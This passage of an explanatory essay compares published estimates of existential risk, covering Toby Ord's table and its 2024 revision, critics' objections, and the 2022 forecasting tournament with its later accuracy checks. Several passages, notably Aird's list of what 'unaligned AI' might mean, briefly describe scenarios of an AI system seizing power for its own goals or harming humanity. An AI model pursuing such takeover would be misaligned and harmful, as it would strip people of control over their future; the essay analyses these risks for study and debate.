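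The way the lists were made also changed. In 2008 the organisers chose the rows, the 2015 figure came from a reading of the literature, and Ord's table was one philosopher's judgement, so different people decided each time which dangers to include and how to weigh them. The 2008 organisers gave nanotechnology two of the eight rows. Bostrom evidently still took the danger seriously, because he used advanced nanotechnology as an example of a new technological risk when he talked about the conference in EarthSky's *Global catastrophic risks discussed by experts*. Attention has since moved elsewhere, and *Extinction of the human species* gives AI and engineered biology as its examples of threatening new technologies.

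The methods changed more than the people involved. Bostrom helped start the collaboration that produced the 2015 report. Sandberg and Ord took part in its workshops, as did Eric Drexler, the engineer who did most to make molecular nanotechnology famous. Nanotechnology therefore lost its place among a fairly small group of people, who may have changed their minds for good reasons or simply become more interested in AI. Only a repeat of the 2008 survey with the same respondents could show how many of them had lowered their estimates.

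## Toby Ord's table of 2020 and its revision

Five years after the Global Challenges report, Ord published his own table in *The Precipice*. It gives his best estimate of the chance that each danger will cause an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years. *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), a podcast with Ord from the week the book came out, covers most of the rows.

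| Danger | Ord's estimate | As a percentage |
|---|---|---|
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 | 10% |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | 3.3% |
| Unforeseen human-caused risks | 1 in 30 | 3.3% |
| Other human-caused risks | 1 in 50 | 2% |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Natural pandemics | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% |
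| Supervolcanic eruption | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% |
| Asteroid or comet impact | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0001% |
| Stellar explosion | 1 in 1,000,000,000 | 0.0000001% |
| All causes | 1 in 6 | 16.7% |

The fourth row now includes nanotechnology. Aird (2020), in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, lists the row's other contents as dystopian scenarios, microbes brought back from other planets, aliens and radical scientific experiments.

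The rows add up to 19%, which is closer to one in five than to one in six. Bracewell's method of multiplying the chances of survival gives 17.8%, which rounds to one in six. AI accounts for slightly more than half of the sum, and the top four rows together account for 98%.

AI ranks first, as in 2015, but the gaps between the risks have changed. Ord's 10% for AI is the top of the 2015 range. His figure for nuclear war is 20 times the 2015 figure, and his figure for engineered pandemics is more than 300 times the 2015 figure for synthetic biology. Ord's definition is somewhat broader because it includes a permanent dystopia, but that can hardly explain a 300-fold difference for pandemics.

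### What the numbers stand for

Ord told his interviewers that it would have been almost irresponsible to write a book about these risks and describe them only in words. A reader told that a risk is "serious" can't tell whether the author means one in a million or something far higher. Ord kept his own estimates in this table, apart from the scientific figures in the rest of the book. Even the asteroid row is partly a personal judgement, because astronomers can calculate the chance of an impact, but someone still has to judge whether people could deflect the asteroid or survive the aftermath on stored food.

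In the caption, Ord says that the estimates show the right order of magnitude and that each "could easily be a factor of 3 higher or lower". On that margin, the risk from AI could be as low as 3.3% and the risk from nuclear war as high as 0.3%, which would still leave the AI risk eleven times as high. AI's lead over nuclear war and climate change is therefore fairly safe. Its lead over engineered pandemics is not, because their risk could be as high as 10% and would exceed AI's if AI were at the bottom of its range.

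The figures also depend on Ord's forecast of how humanity will respond to these dangers. If people mostly kept ignoring them, he would put the total risk at about one in three, rather than one in six. He expected AI and biotechnology to produce near misses that nobody could ignore, and thought that people would then act. If that response reduced only those two risks, their combined probability without it would be about 29%, compared with 13% in the table. Someone who assumes no such response could therefore give a much higher figure for AI than Ord while agreeing with him about how dangerous the technology is.

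Wiblin asked how seriously people should take the one-in-six estimate, and Ord defended his choice to include humanity's response to the risks. He said that a probability normally means a best guess about what will happen, whereas "business as usual" is hard to define. It might mean that current efforts stay at the same level, or that they keep growing at the same rate.

Ord also dates a catastrophe, unusually, from the moment when humanity loses its potential, even if the deaths come later. For an asteroid, that would be the last moment when launching a deflection mission or starting to store food could have helped. If warming passes a point of no return before 2120 and civilisation collapses two centuries later, Ord includes the catastrophe in his hundred years, while a forecaster who counts only deaths before the deadline would leave it out.

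### How AI reached one in ten

Ord's 10% figure for AI is the product of two guesses. He gave a 50% chance that people will create something more intelligent than humanity this century. If they do, he gave an 80% chance that humanity will come through the transition still in charge of its future, which leaves a 20% chance that it won't.

He based the second guess on a comparison with other animals. Humans, rather than blackbirds or orangutans, decide what happens to life on Earth because humans are more intelligent and can communicate and work together across generations. A more intelligent system would take that advantage away.

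The first guess has limited influence on the result. Someone who is certain that such a system will arrive, but accepts Ord's 20% chance of losing control, only doubles the total to 20%. The second guess could fall much further. If the chance of arrival stays at 50%, AI drops below engineered pandemics when the chance of losing control is under about 7%, and below nuclear war when it is under 0.2%, or one in 500. The comparison with orangutans is a reason to expect some danger, but it can't be used to determine whether the chance is 20% or 2%.

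Arden Koehler, one of the interviewers, asked Ord why he rated engineered pandemics more than 300 times as likely as natural ones to end humanity. Ord first pointed to humanity's long record of surviving natural hazards. He then explained that natural pathogens evolve to spread, and killing the host benefits them only when it helps them do so, whereas someone designing a weapon may be trying to kill as many people as possible. He thought that research that makes pathogens more dangerous in order to study them contributed little of the risk, because the results are not very different from wild strains. He was more worried about military programmes and about cults that want to kill everyone, although a cult would have far fewer resources than an army.

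Ord estimated that nuclear war and climate change each posed a hundred times less risk than AI because he could not find a convincing way for either to end humanity. In *The Precipice Revisited* (2024), a talk on how the risks had changed since the book, he explained his nuclear figure by saying that scientists knew of no mechanism by which an all-out war with the arsenals of the time would kill everyone. He also said there was no solid account of how such a war would end civilisation for good.

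Ord had expected to rule out an existential catastrophe from climate change. He found a paper in *Nature* concluding that no amount of carbon dioxide could start a runaway greenhouse effect, in which the oceans evaporate and temperatures rise by hundreds of degrees. But scientists were less sure about a milder version, the moist greenhouse effect, which might add about 40°C. They thought it probably couldn't happen, but some models suggested it could. His estimate of one in a thousand largely reflects this remaining doubt.

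Wiblin and colleagues quote Ord's estimate that wars between great powers effectively pose more than a percentage point of existential risk over the century, at least ten times the table's figure for nuclear war. War can raise other risks, for instance by giving states a reason to develop engineered pathogens or rush dangerous technology. The table assigns each catastrophe to its final cause, so it can't show how much of the risk from AI or engineered disease would disappear if the great powers stayed at peace.

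### Aird on precision and scope

Aird admired the book and thought the table worth publishing, but he worried that people would anchor on Ord's figures, starting from them and adjusting too little. He admitted that merely learning Ord's views had moved his own considerably. When a reader asked whether anyone else had worked as hard on such estimates, the only comparably broad source he could offer was the 2008 survey, whose total of 19% is close to Ord's. Aird pointed out that the survey came from the institute where Ord worked, so the agreement might reflect shared opinions.

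Aird was also surprised by Ord's factor of three. Asteroid risk can be estimated from observations and established models, but he thought that most of the other rows might have the wrong order of magnitude even after years of research. The claim was more surprising because Ord had argued in earlier work that analysts should allow for the chance that their whole analysis is mistaken. One reader replied that the factor follows from rounding, since rounding an estimate to the nearest power of ten on a logarithmic scale changes it by at most a factor of the square root of ten, about 3.16. That explains the factor for the entries of one in 1,000, but not for one in 30 and one in 50, which are not powers of ten and look more precise. Aird acknowledged that Ord may have meant only that an error of this size would not surprise him, and that larger errors were possible.

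Aird also could not tell what "unaligned AI" in the top row included, and this question matters more for the ranking. The term could cover a system that seizes power in pursuit of its own goals, the scenario Ord discussed at greatest length. It could also cover a system that makes a catastrophic mistake while trying to follow instructions, one that faithfully serves an owner who wants to rule the world, or one that does what people say they value and so destroys what they would value on reflection. It could also include a system that has no goals at all but destabilises nuclear deterrence.

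Ord mentioned some of these possibilities elsewhere in the book, including deliberate misuse and people gradually handing over more and more power to AI systems. If his 10% covers only the first scenario, the total for AI should be higher. Aird doubted that Ord had left the rest out because they were negligible, since Ord included stellar explosions at one in a billion.

Aird also found some of the probabilities in the lower rows surprisingly high. Ord gave "other environmental damage", such as loss of biodiversity or exhaustion of resources, the same probability as nuclear war and ten times that of a natural pandemic. The five dangers in the "other human-caused" row add up to about 2%, so at least one must have a probability of 0.4% or more, which is at least four times that of nuclear war. Ord did not say which one. Aird guessed that it might be dystopia or nanotechnology, and suggested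 that people who accepted the table should probably pay more attention to such neglected risks.

### Critics who want lower figures

One reader of Aird's post thought Ord's estimates were too high because some people live in remote villages or travel in submarines, and it is hard to see how a pandemic would reach all of them. The reader also argued that if engineered pandemics had a 3% chance of ending humanity, smaller ones that kill a tenth of the population should be much more frequent, yet nobody has seen one.

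Another participant answered that small engineered pandemics would appear only once genetic engineering was widespread, so their absence so far means little. Someone else argued that certain dangers rarely come in small versions. For example, an AI system with the means and motive to kill 10% of humanity would probably have the means and motive to kill everyone. But others knew of no strong argument that total AI catastrophes were much more likely than partial ones, and noted that past wars and pandemics were steadily rarer at higher death tolls.

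The philosopher David Thorstad made a more sustained attack in "Exaggerating the Risks", a series on his blog, which he began while a research fellow at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute. He started with Ord's climate figure and argued that Ord's discussion did not support it. In later parts he made the same complaint about engineered pandemics.

Thorstad compared Ord's treatment of climate with *Climate change and longtermism*, a report by John Halstead, another researcher interested in existential risk. Halstead put the most likely warming at about 2.7°C and the chance of 4°C at around 5%. His best guess for the indirect risk of existential catastrophe was about 1 in 100,000, and he struggled to get it above 1 in 1,000. Ord's central estimate is thus roughly the highest figure Halstead could justify.

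Ord had already partly conceded the point about support. He told Wiblin and colleagues that his pages on each risk would not compel readers to accept his number, and that he gave it because they would want to know what he thought. This is a fair defence of publishing the table, but a weaker one of using it as evidence, as others often have.

AI would still rank first if the figure for climate change were lower. If Halstead is right, Ord's AI figure is 10,000 times the climate figure instead of 100 times. Thorstad's objection affects AI's rank only if it also applies to the AI figure, and he thinks it does. He reviewed a detailed argument for AI risk by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith and estimated a much lower probability than Carlsmith did. He also discusses whether extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence in the podcast interview *Evidence, uncertainty, and existential risk*.

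Thorstad separately objects to what people conclude from high estimates. At a constant risk of one in six per century, humanity would have a 16% chance of surviving ten centuries and would last about six centuries on average. Ord agreed that such a period could not last long, and expected that humanity would either fail or bring the risk down. Thorstad argues that if the risk stays high, preventing a catastrophe this century adds only a few more centuries, so the effort has astronomical value only if the risk soon falls steeply and stays low. He doubts that it will, and has criticised the argument that settling space would make humanity safe.

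A critic in the online discussion of *The Precipice Revisited* went much further on nuclear war, putting the annual risk of extinction at about 1 in 170 billion. The critic calculated that Ord's figure for existential catastrophe was about 840,000 times higher. Another participant objected that nobody could be so confident in a single model. Giving a 1% weight to a model with an annual risk of one in ten million alone would raise the estimate about 170-fold. The critic replied that an alarming model doesn't deserve much weight merely because someone can construct it, and that deaths in past wars suggested a very low starting probability.

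The two then argued over an analogy with human height. The critic said height data show that nobody born in 2024 will grow tall enough to reach from the Earth to the Sun. The other participant answered that people know this from biology and physics, which rule it out for several reasons, and that a statistical curve alone would not justify such certainty. Nuclear war has no equally firm limits. Later in the discussion the critic used an annual figure about 90 times higher than the first, though still about 9,000 times lower than Ord's. Such a large change suggests that the calculation is far less certain than its result implies.

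### What changed by 2024

In his 2024 talk, Ord said that climate risk had gone down, nuclear risk had gone up, and the changes for pandemics and AI were mixed. He gave no new probabilities, explaining that the old ones were rounded, usually to the nearest factor of ten, and that none of the risks had moved that far. With that rounding, the risk from climate change would have to fall below about 1 in 3,200 before its entry changed to 1 in 10,000.

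Ord gave two reasons for being less worried about climate change. First, the world was no longer following the highest of the standard emissions scenarios, on which many of the direst predictions rested, and seemed to be heading for somewhere between the two lowest. Second, scientists had narrowed their estimate of climate sensitivity, the warming that follows a doubling of carbon dioxide. The likely range used to be 1.5 to 4.5°C, which left about a one in six chance of a higher value, and much of the existential risk came from that chance. The new range was 2.5 to 4°C, with a 95% chance that the true value was below 5°C. Ord noted that the first change came from human action, while the second was a discovery that the danger had always been smaller than people feared.

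In the discussion of *The Precipice Revisited*, a reader pointed out that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that reviews climate science, had also lowered its estimates of the temperatures at which serious harm occurs. The person who replied, apparently Ord, accepted that this was serious bad news and said that "mixed" might be a better summary for climate too.

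Nuclear risk had risen for several reasons. In the book, Ord had called a great-power war in the coming decade almost unthinkable, but Russia then invaded Ukraine. New START, the last major treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals, was due to expire in February 2026. He thought stockpiles would most likely grow, which would weaken the main reason for his low estimate of nuclear risk. The MacArthur Foundation had also stopped funding work on nuclear peace and arms reduction, after supplying about 45% of the money for it. Nuclear war and climate change had tied in the 2020 table, so his update puts nuclear war ahead, though only slightly if climate risk is really "mixed".

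COVID-19 had shown how badly governments cope with a pandemic, and spending on defence against the next one remained disappointing. But several vaccines were ready within a year, whereas the fastest previous vaccine for a disease that lacked one had taken ten. Ord was hopeful about cleaner indoor air and about sequencing all the genetic material in a sample, which could reveal a new pathogen before anyone knew to look for it. However, he expected language models to make it easier for people with few skills to produce a biological weapon.

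For AI, the biggest change was in the kind of system at the frontier. When Ord wrote the book, the leading systems were agents trained to win games, with no information about human values. By 2024 they were language models, which were trained on vast amounts of human writing and were not inherently agents, so the scenario behind his 10% did not directly apply. He thought the remaining problem was to make human values guide their behavior, and that their abilities might level off near those of the people who wrote their training text. He considered the race between the largest technology companies a change for the worse and the new government interest a change for the better.

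The reassuring half of this assessment quickly became dated. Ord had said that people would probably be able to build powerful agents out of language models, and a later commenter noted that companies were already doing so, citing the ability of Anthropic's Claude to operate a computer. Another commenter doubted that the evidence pointed to a plateau at the human level. By 2026 agents built from language models were in wide commercial use, which brings AI closer to the scenario Ord had in mind when writing the book.

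## The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022

Many people quoted Ord's table, but it recorded one philosopher's opinion. Ezra Karger, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, and Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose research identified the first superforecasters, wanted to know whether other informed people would give similar figures. Karger said in an interview that he had looked for earlier group estimates and found little beyond a few policy reports and a conference survey (probably the Oxford one of 2008) that people had filled in very quickly (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*).

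The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022, with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. *Forecasting existential risks* (Karger et al., 2023), a working paper of about 800 pages, reported the results, and a shorter journal article followed in 2025. The organisers hoped the two groups would share what they knew and bring their forecasts closer together, but the forecasts hardly changed.

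### Four stages and 59 questions

Every participant had to estimate the main risks for 2030, 2050 and 2100. Each also received a random selection of 45 shorter-run questions, on topics like the cost of the largest AI training run, and could answer more. Karger said the team spent about six months on definitions because earlier writers had used "AI risk" for everything from annoyance to extinction. The definition of an AI-caused existential catastrophe was about three pages long.

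In the first stage, participants made their forecasts alone. The organisers then put superforecasters in teams with other superforecasters, and experts in teams with experts from all the fields. In the third stage, they merged each team of superforecasters with a team of experts. Finally, every team reviewed the other teams' conclusions and could revise its forecasts again. Participants explained their forecasts in writing throughout, and produced more than five million words. According to Clancy (2023), in *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk*, they typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament.

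Tetlock's team advertised for participants on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for a movement that tries to find out how to do the most good and often prioritizes existential risk. Two analysts classified the applicants by their publications and work history, and a third settled disagreements. The experts included specialists in AI, nuclear weapons, biology and climate, as well as people who study existential risk in general. Karger said there were only about ten nuclear specialists, and only 14 specialists in biological risk answered the opening survey.

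About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Attending a meetup is a weak tie to the movement, but a random sample of nuclear or AI researchers would surely include far fewer people who had done so. The working paper warned against treating the experts who signed up as representative of their fields.

Dropout probably made the problem worse. About 51% of the experts left before the end, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, leaving roughly 39 experts and 72 superforecasters. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement argued that joining was a much stranger decision for a working scientist than for a hobbyist forecaster. The experts who joined and stayed may therefore have been unusually open to unorthodox ideas, including the idea that AI could kill everyone. The commenter suggested testing this with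 personality questionnaires and a comparison group of academics from unrelated fields.

### Rewarding predictions about other people

The organisers could not reward correct predictions of extinction, because nobody would be alive to collect the prize. They instead offered participants money for accurate answers to questions that would soon be settled, for explanations that persuaded others, and for predicting what other participants would say, a method known as reciprocal or intersubjective scoring.

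Suppose that Ana thinks AI has a 5% chance of causing extinction by 2100. She predicts that the superforecasters' median will be 0.5% and the AI experts' median 2%. Ben thinks the risk is 0.2% and assumes that both groups agree with him, so he predicts 0.2% for both medians. The actual medians were 0.38% and 3%. Ana's predictions are wrong by factors of 1.3 and 1.5, and Ben's by factors of 1.9 and 15, so Ana wins on any scoring rule that uses these ratios. Her own 5% estimate doesn't affect her score, and the organisers can pay her as soon as the tournament ends.

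The rationale for the method is that someone who expects the other group to think carefully can best predict its answer by thinking carefully too. Karger and colleagues had proposed such scores in 2022, and also wanted to use them to judge the quality of people's explanations and the usefulness of policies. People who score well also tend to forecast accurately over short periods, though nobody knows whether this holds for forecasts reaching to 2100. The method's obvious weakness is that if both groups share a mistake, the best scores go to the people who most accurately predict the mistaken answer.

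### The estimates for 2100

These are the medians for extinction (fewer than 5,000 survivors) by 2100:

| Cause | Superforecasters | Experts | Which experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any cause | 1% | 6% | All fields |
| AI | 0.38% | 3% | AI specialists |
| Nuclear war | 0.074% | 0.55% | Nuclear specialists |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.01% | 1% | Specialists in biological risk |
| Natural hazards, such as asteroids | 0.004% | 0.004% | No single field |

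AI ranks first in both columns, but the expert column combines answers from different groups. AI specialists gave the 3% for AI and nuclear specialists gave the 0.55% for nuclear war, so the comparison depends partly on whether one profession is more pessimistic than the other. The superforecasters' column doesn't have this problem, because the same group answered every question.

As in the 2008 survey, the estimates for separate causes add up to less than the total. The superforecasters' estimates for the four causes sum to less than 0.5%, compared with 1% for any cause, perhaps because some participants allowed for dangers that weren't listed. Human-caused climate change, for example, has no separate row. Participants did forecast how much the planet would warm, and the two groups largely agreed.

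The superforecasters and the specialists differed by a factor of seven or eight on the risk of extinction from AI and from nuclear war, but they nearly agreed on how the two risks compare. The superforecasters thought AI 5.1 times as likely as nuclear war to cause extinction, and the specialists' figures give a ratio of 5.5. The Forecasting Research Institute described AI as the topic of greatest disagreement and nuclear war as the topic of least, but it measured the gap in percentage points, which makes disagreements about small risks look small.

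The groups agreed much less about engineered pathogens. The superforecasters' estimate of the risk was 38 times lower than their estimate for AI, while the specialists' was only three times lower, the same ratio as in Ord's table. For natural hazards, where forecasters can start from past frequencies, the two groups' medians were nearly identical. Before the tournament, Karger had thought that experts might simply give higher numbers for everything, and he took this result as evidence against that.

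The superforecasters' median probability of a catastrophe (more than 10% of humanity dead) was 9%, and the experts' was 20%. For a catastrophe caused by AI, the medians were 2.13% and 12%. The superforecasters considered nuclear war a more likely cause of catastrophe than AI. Their estimates for AI (2.13%) and pathogens of all kinds (1.8%) add up to less than half of their 9% total, and nuclear war is the only other cause in the table that could account for much of the rest.

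The superforecasters ranked nuclear war above AI as a cause of catastrophe but below it as a cause of extinction, because they expected more survivors from a war. Their probability of extinction from AI was about one-sixth of their probability of catastrophe from AI, compared with one-eightieth for engineered pathogens. For the AI specialists, the ratio for AI was one-quarter. In the 2008 and 2015 tables the two AI probabilities were equal, so the people in this tournament took partial AI disasters much more seriously than the earlier estimators did.

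The nuclear figures puzzled some readers. The specialists put the risk of extinction from nuclear war at 0.55%, more than five times Ord's figure for any existential catastrophe from nuclear war, even though their forecast ends twenty years earlier. One commenter on the announcement found this especially odd because so many of the experts had ties to effective altruism, where estimates of nuclear extinction risk tend to be low. Another was surprised that superforecasters thought nuclear war seven times as likely as an engineered pathogen to cause extinction, since Ord's table rates engineered pandemics a much greater risk than nuclear war.

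### The pathogen figures come from seven specialists

The organisers left questions about extinction and catastrophe from pathogens out of the main tournament, probably for safety reasons, and asked them in surveys before and after it. The tournament paid people for persuasive explanations, and the most persuasive way to explain how an engineered disease could kill everyone would be to describe the disease.

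As a result, these figures did not go through the four stages of discussion, and few specialists provided them. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* reports that 14 specialists completed the survey before the tournament and only seven completed the one afterwards, while the number of superforecasters fell from 89 to 73. The 1% is the median of just seven answers, so it might have been quite different if one or two more specialists had dropped out.

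Between the two surveys, the superforecasters' estimate of extinction from engineered pathogens fell about tenfold, while the specialists' rose slightly. Both groups also lowered their estimates of extinction from natural pathogens about tenfold, but neither changed its catastrophe estimates nearly as much. Months of working with very small probabilities may have made people more willing to report them. The specialists' figures might also have changed because half the specialists had left.

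In the main tournament, participants forecast smaller outbreaks, for which they had centuries of data. In *The Extinction Tournament*, Scott Alexander worked out a base rate of about 20% by 2100 for natural plagues of that size. Superforecasters gave 4% and experts 8%. He thought both forecasts were reasonable, because medicine has improved greatly since most of the plagues in the record.

### Why the arguments changed so few minds

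The two groups did not disagree mainly about whether AI would advance. The experts' median forecast for the arrival of an advanced AI system, which the organisers defined by a long list of abilities, was 2046, and the superforecasters' was 2060. Their median dates for an AI system having written at least three *New York Times* bestsellers were 2038 and 2050. The groups also gave similar forecasts of AI performance on three standard tests in 2030.

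AI experts and superforecasters disagreed about what such systems would do to the world. AI experts gave a 25% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2100. Superforecasters gave 2% to 3%, because they expected new abilities to spread gradually and under regulation. Different expectations about when such systems will arrive explain only part of the gap between the groups' estimates of extinction risk from AI. In a survey after the tournament, the organisers asked superforecasters to suppose that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system with roughly the full range of human abilities, would exist by 2070. Their median estimate for extinction from AI rose from 0.38% to 1%, a third of the AI experts' unconditional figure.

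People worried about AI argued that progress would continue, that it would be hard to give AI systems goals compatible with human values, and that companies and governments would use powerful systems anyway. The sceptics expected regulation, limited data or some other obstacle to slow the gains from building larger models. They also had more faith that researchers could control the systems, and thought that people would refuse to use clearly dangerous ones. Karger cautioned that research assistants had to condense an enormous amount of text to produce these summaries.

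*The Extinction Tournament* quotes at length from an account by Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most, of arguing for his view. McCluskey wrote that many superforecasters suspected the recent advances were hype, like earlier waves of enthusiasm that had ended in disappointment. They pointed to technologies such as the internet, which had affected economic growth less than its admirers predicted. He could not get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed. His main success was with someone who could not see how a machine could ever understand causes. After McCluskey referred him to the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on causality, the man began to think the problem might be solvable, though he probably had other doubts that they never discussed.

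McCluskey also met nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning, although he dealt with only a small fraction of the participants. If his experience was typical, the superforecasters had little reason to defer to the experts on AI.

Other participants blamed the format. They debated in written comment threads, often with a dozen or so people they knew only by username. One recalled spending about 90 minutes on an initial forecast, then usually waiting more than a week for a reply and forgetting the details in the meantime. Another wanted to set up calls to find out the assumptions behind people's numbers. A third suspected that strong team identities had made both sides stubborn. With 59 questions to cover, nobody could spend long on the few that mattered most for AI, such as how suddenly a system might go from human ability to far beyond it.

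More discussion might not have brought the two sides closer. Karger's institute later recruited 22 people for a longer discussion of AI alone. It chose a worried group, who put the risk from AI by 2100 at about 25%, and a sceptical group, who put it at 0.1%. They spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the subject, and Karger thought each side understood the other's arguments by the end, but their estimates barely converged. He and his colleagues also looked for events before 2030 that would narrow the gap, and the most useful one they found would be expected to reduce it by only about one percentage point.

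The two groups in the same project agreed much more about the distant future. Over the next thousand years, the worried group gave a 40% chance of a very bad outcome from AI, and the sceptics gave 30%. These outcomes included extinction, and a fall of at least half in the human population together with a large drop in wellbeing. Both groups thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform people in nearly all economically important areas by 2100. So these sceptics mostly expected powerful AI this century and real danger from it much later. The tournament's superforecasters may have held a similar view, so their low figure for 2100 may not mean they were very confident that AI is safe.

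In their journal article, Karger and colleagues suggest a less flattering explanation, that participants may have looked for evidence that confirmed what they already believed. This is easier when forecasts can't be proved wrong for decades. If participants had weighed the evidence as Bayes' theorem requires, four months of shared arguments should have moved at least some of them. The strongest believers in AI risk gave extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, where they could soon have been proved wrong. This fits the explanation, but someone who sincerely expected AI to become dangerous only after 2030 would have forecast the same way. The sceptics were just as hard to persuade, and they could not soon be proved wrong either.

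### People who worried about everything

Participants who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for nuclear weapons and biological threats. These dangers have little in common technically, so the most likely reason is a general outlook that affects all three estimates. Karger suggested that people differ in how fragile they think the world is and in how well they expect governments to respond to trouble. If so, an AI expert's 3% estimate would reflect a general view of human institutions as well as knowledge of AI.

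General pessimism raises all of a person's estimates but affects their order less, so the ranking is somewhat more reliable than the levels. This holds only when the same people have estimated all of the risks. It therefore helps little with the expert column, where each group of specialists estimated the risk they specialize in.

The people who were best at predicting other participants' answers gave lower estimates of every risk. This seems to favour the superforecasters, since good judgment about people may go along with good judgment about the world. But the medians may have produced part of the result. A superforecaster who puts AI extinction at 0.38% and assumes that everyone agrees is exactly right about the superforecasters' median and wrong about the AI experts' median by a factor of eight. Someone who makes the same assumption but gives 25% is wrong by a factor of 66 about the superforecasters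 and a factor of eight about the experts. The second person gets a much worse score for the same mistake because most participants gave low figures. Karger and colleagues did find that strong believers in AI risk overestimated how worried the others were.

### What outside reviewers made of it

Alexander had put the chance of extinction from AI at 33%, and the tournament's low figures made him uncomfortable. He decided that bad incentives could not explain them, because most of the money was for other questions and nobody gains much by lowering an answer from 3% to 0.4%. He also rejected the idea that the participants were foolish, since both groups gave sensible answers to questions with good historical data. He was less impressed by the arguments that McCluskey reported, and thought that many participants had not encountered the case for AI extinction before. He lowered his estimate to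 between 20% and 25%, which is still at least 50 times the superforecasters' median.

The Unjournal, which organises public reviews of research, published two reviews of the working paper, *Evaluation 1 of "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2024) and *Evaluation 2 of "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2024). The reviewers wanted more statistical measures and formal tests. The Unjournal later used the AI model Claude to compare the working paper with the journal version. According to that comparison, the journal version still lacked these additions, though The Unjournal said the assessment might be wrong.

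Readers of the announcement also complained about the narrow 95% confidence interval for the superforecasters' median on total extinction, whose upper limit was only about twice the lower one. The interval describes how much the median would vary if the organisers drew another similar sample, not how precisely the participants could forecast an unprecedented event. It would be narrow even if every participant were deeply unsure, and it is narrower still because people tend to round to the same few numbers.

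Karger said that researchers do not know how to obtain reliable forecasts of very unlikely events. Most of the evidence on good forecasting comes from questions where the right answer lies between 20% and 80%, and almost every figure in the extinction table is below 5%. The format of the answer may also matter, since members of the public gave far lower estimates when asked for odds instead of percentages. The short-run results do not show which side to trust either, because the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* found no correlation between short-run accuracy and beliefs about existential risk.

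## What has tested the tournament's forecasters since

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. (The organisers presumably reached 172 by counting each date and variant of the 59 questions separately.) In September 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute published *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, which scored the participants on these 38 questions about AI, renewable energy, carbon capture, nuclear weapons and bioweapons.

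The Forecasting Research Institute reports accuracy in standard deviations, which measure how widely individual scores spread. Superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field scored almost the same. The most accurate group of participants beat the least accurate by 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. That is roughly the difference between 43rd and 50th place out of 100. Educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, which would put them around 97th.

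The participants did less well against two simple algorithms, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. Individual forecasters failed to beat either. The median of all their forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual, but there was only weak evidence that it beat the no-change algorithm and no evidence that it beat the trend algorithm. The algorithms did well partly because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen. Anyone who habitually gives drastic events a low probability will score well on such questions until a drastic event occurs.

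### Too slow on AI, too fast on climate technology

Both groups underestimated AI progress. The institute checked how much probability each had given to the actual results on three standard tests of language models and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the Olympiad in July 2025.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
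|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (academic knowledge) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report that the median superforecaster expected AI to win its first Olympiad gold in 2035, and the median expert in 2030. It happened in 2025, ten years earlier than the superforecasters' median and five years earlier than the experts'.

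How much credit the experts deserve depends on the scoring rule. The Brier score, a common choice, squares the distance between the forecast and the outcome, so zero is perfect and one is the worst possible. On the Olympiad question, the superforecasters' 2.3% would score 0.95 and the experts' 8.6% would score 0.84, so both forecasts were poor and the experts' was only slightly better. The ratio of the two probabilities favours the experts more clearly, because they thought the result 3.7 times as likely as the superforecasters did. The four AI questions are far from independent, since language models that improved faster than expected probably account for all four surprises. The evidence in the experts' favour is therefore much weaker than the ratio of about 65 to 1 that comes from multiplying the four ratios as if the questions were independent.

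A separate contest on AI benchmarks, held from 2021 to 2023, produced a similar pattern. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that AI experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress at first. By the second year, it reports, the experts' forecasts had improved, while the superforecasters' were still too low.

By contrast, the forecasters overestimated progress in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, compared with median forecasts of $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. Machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year. The superforecasters had expected 32 times as much and the experts 60 times as much.

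In all six cases the experts expected faster technical change than the superforecasters did. This helped their accuracy on AI but hurt it on climate, which may partly explain why the overall scores were so close. The experts' better record on AI could therefore come from a general tendency to expect fast progress as well as from knowledge of the field, though different specialists presumably made the AI and climate forecasts.

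### What accuracy says about the estimates for 2100

The correlations between participants' short-run accuracy and their risk estimates for 2100 were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. So neither side can claim that the tournament's better forecasters agreed with it.

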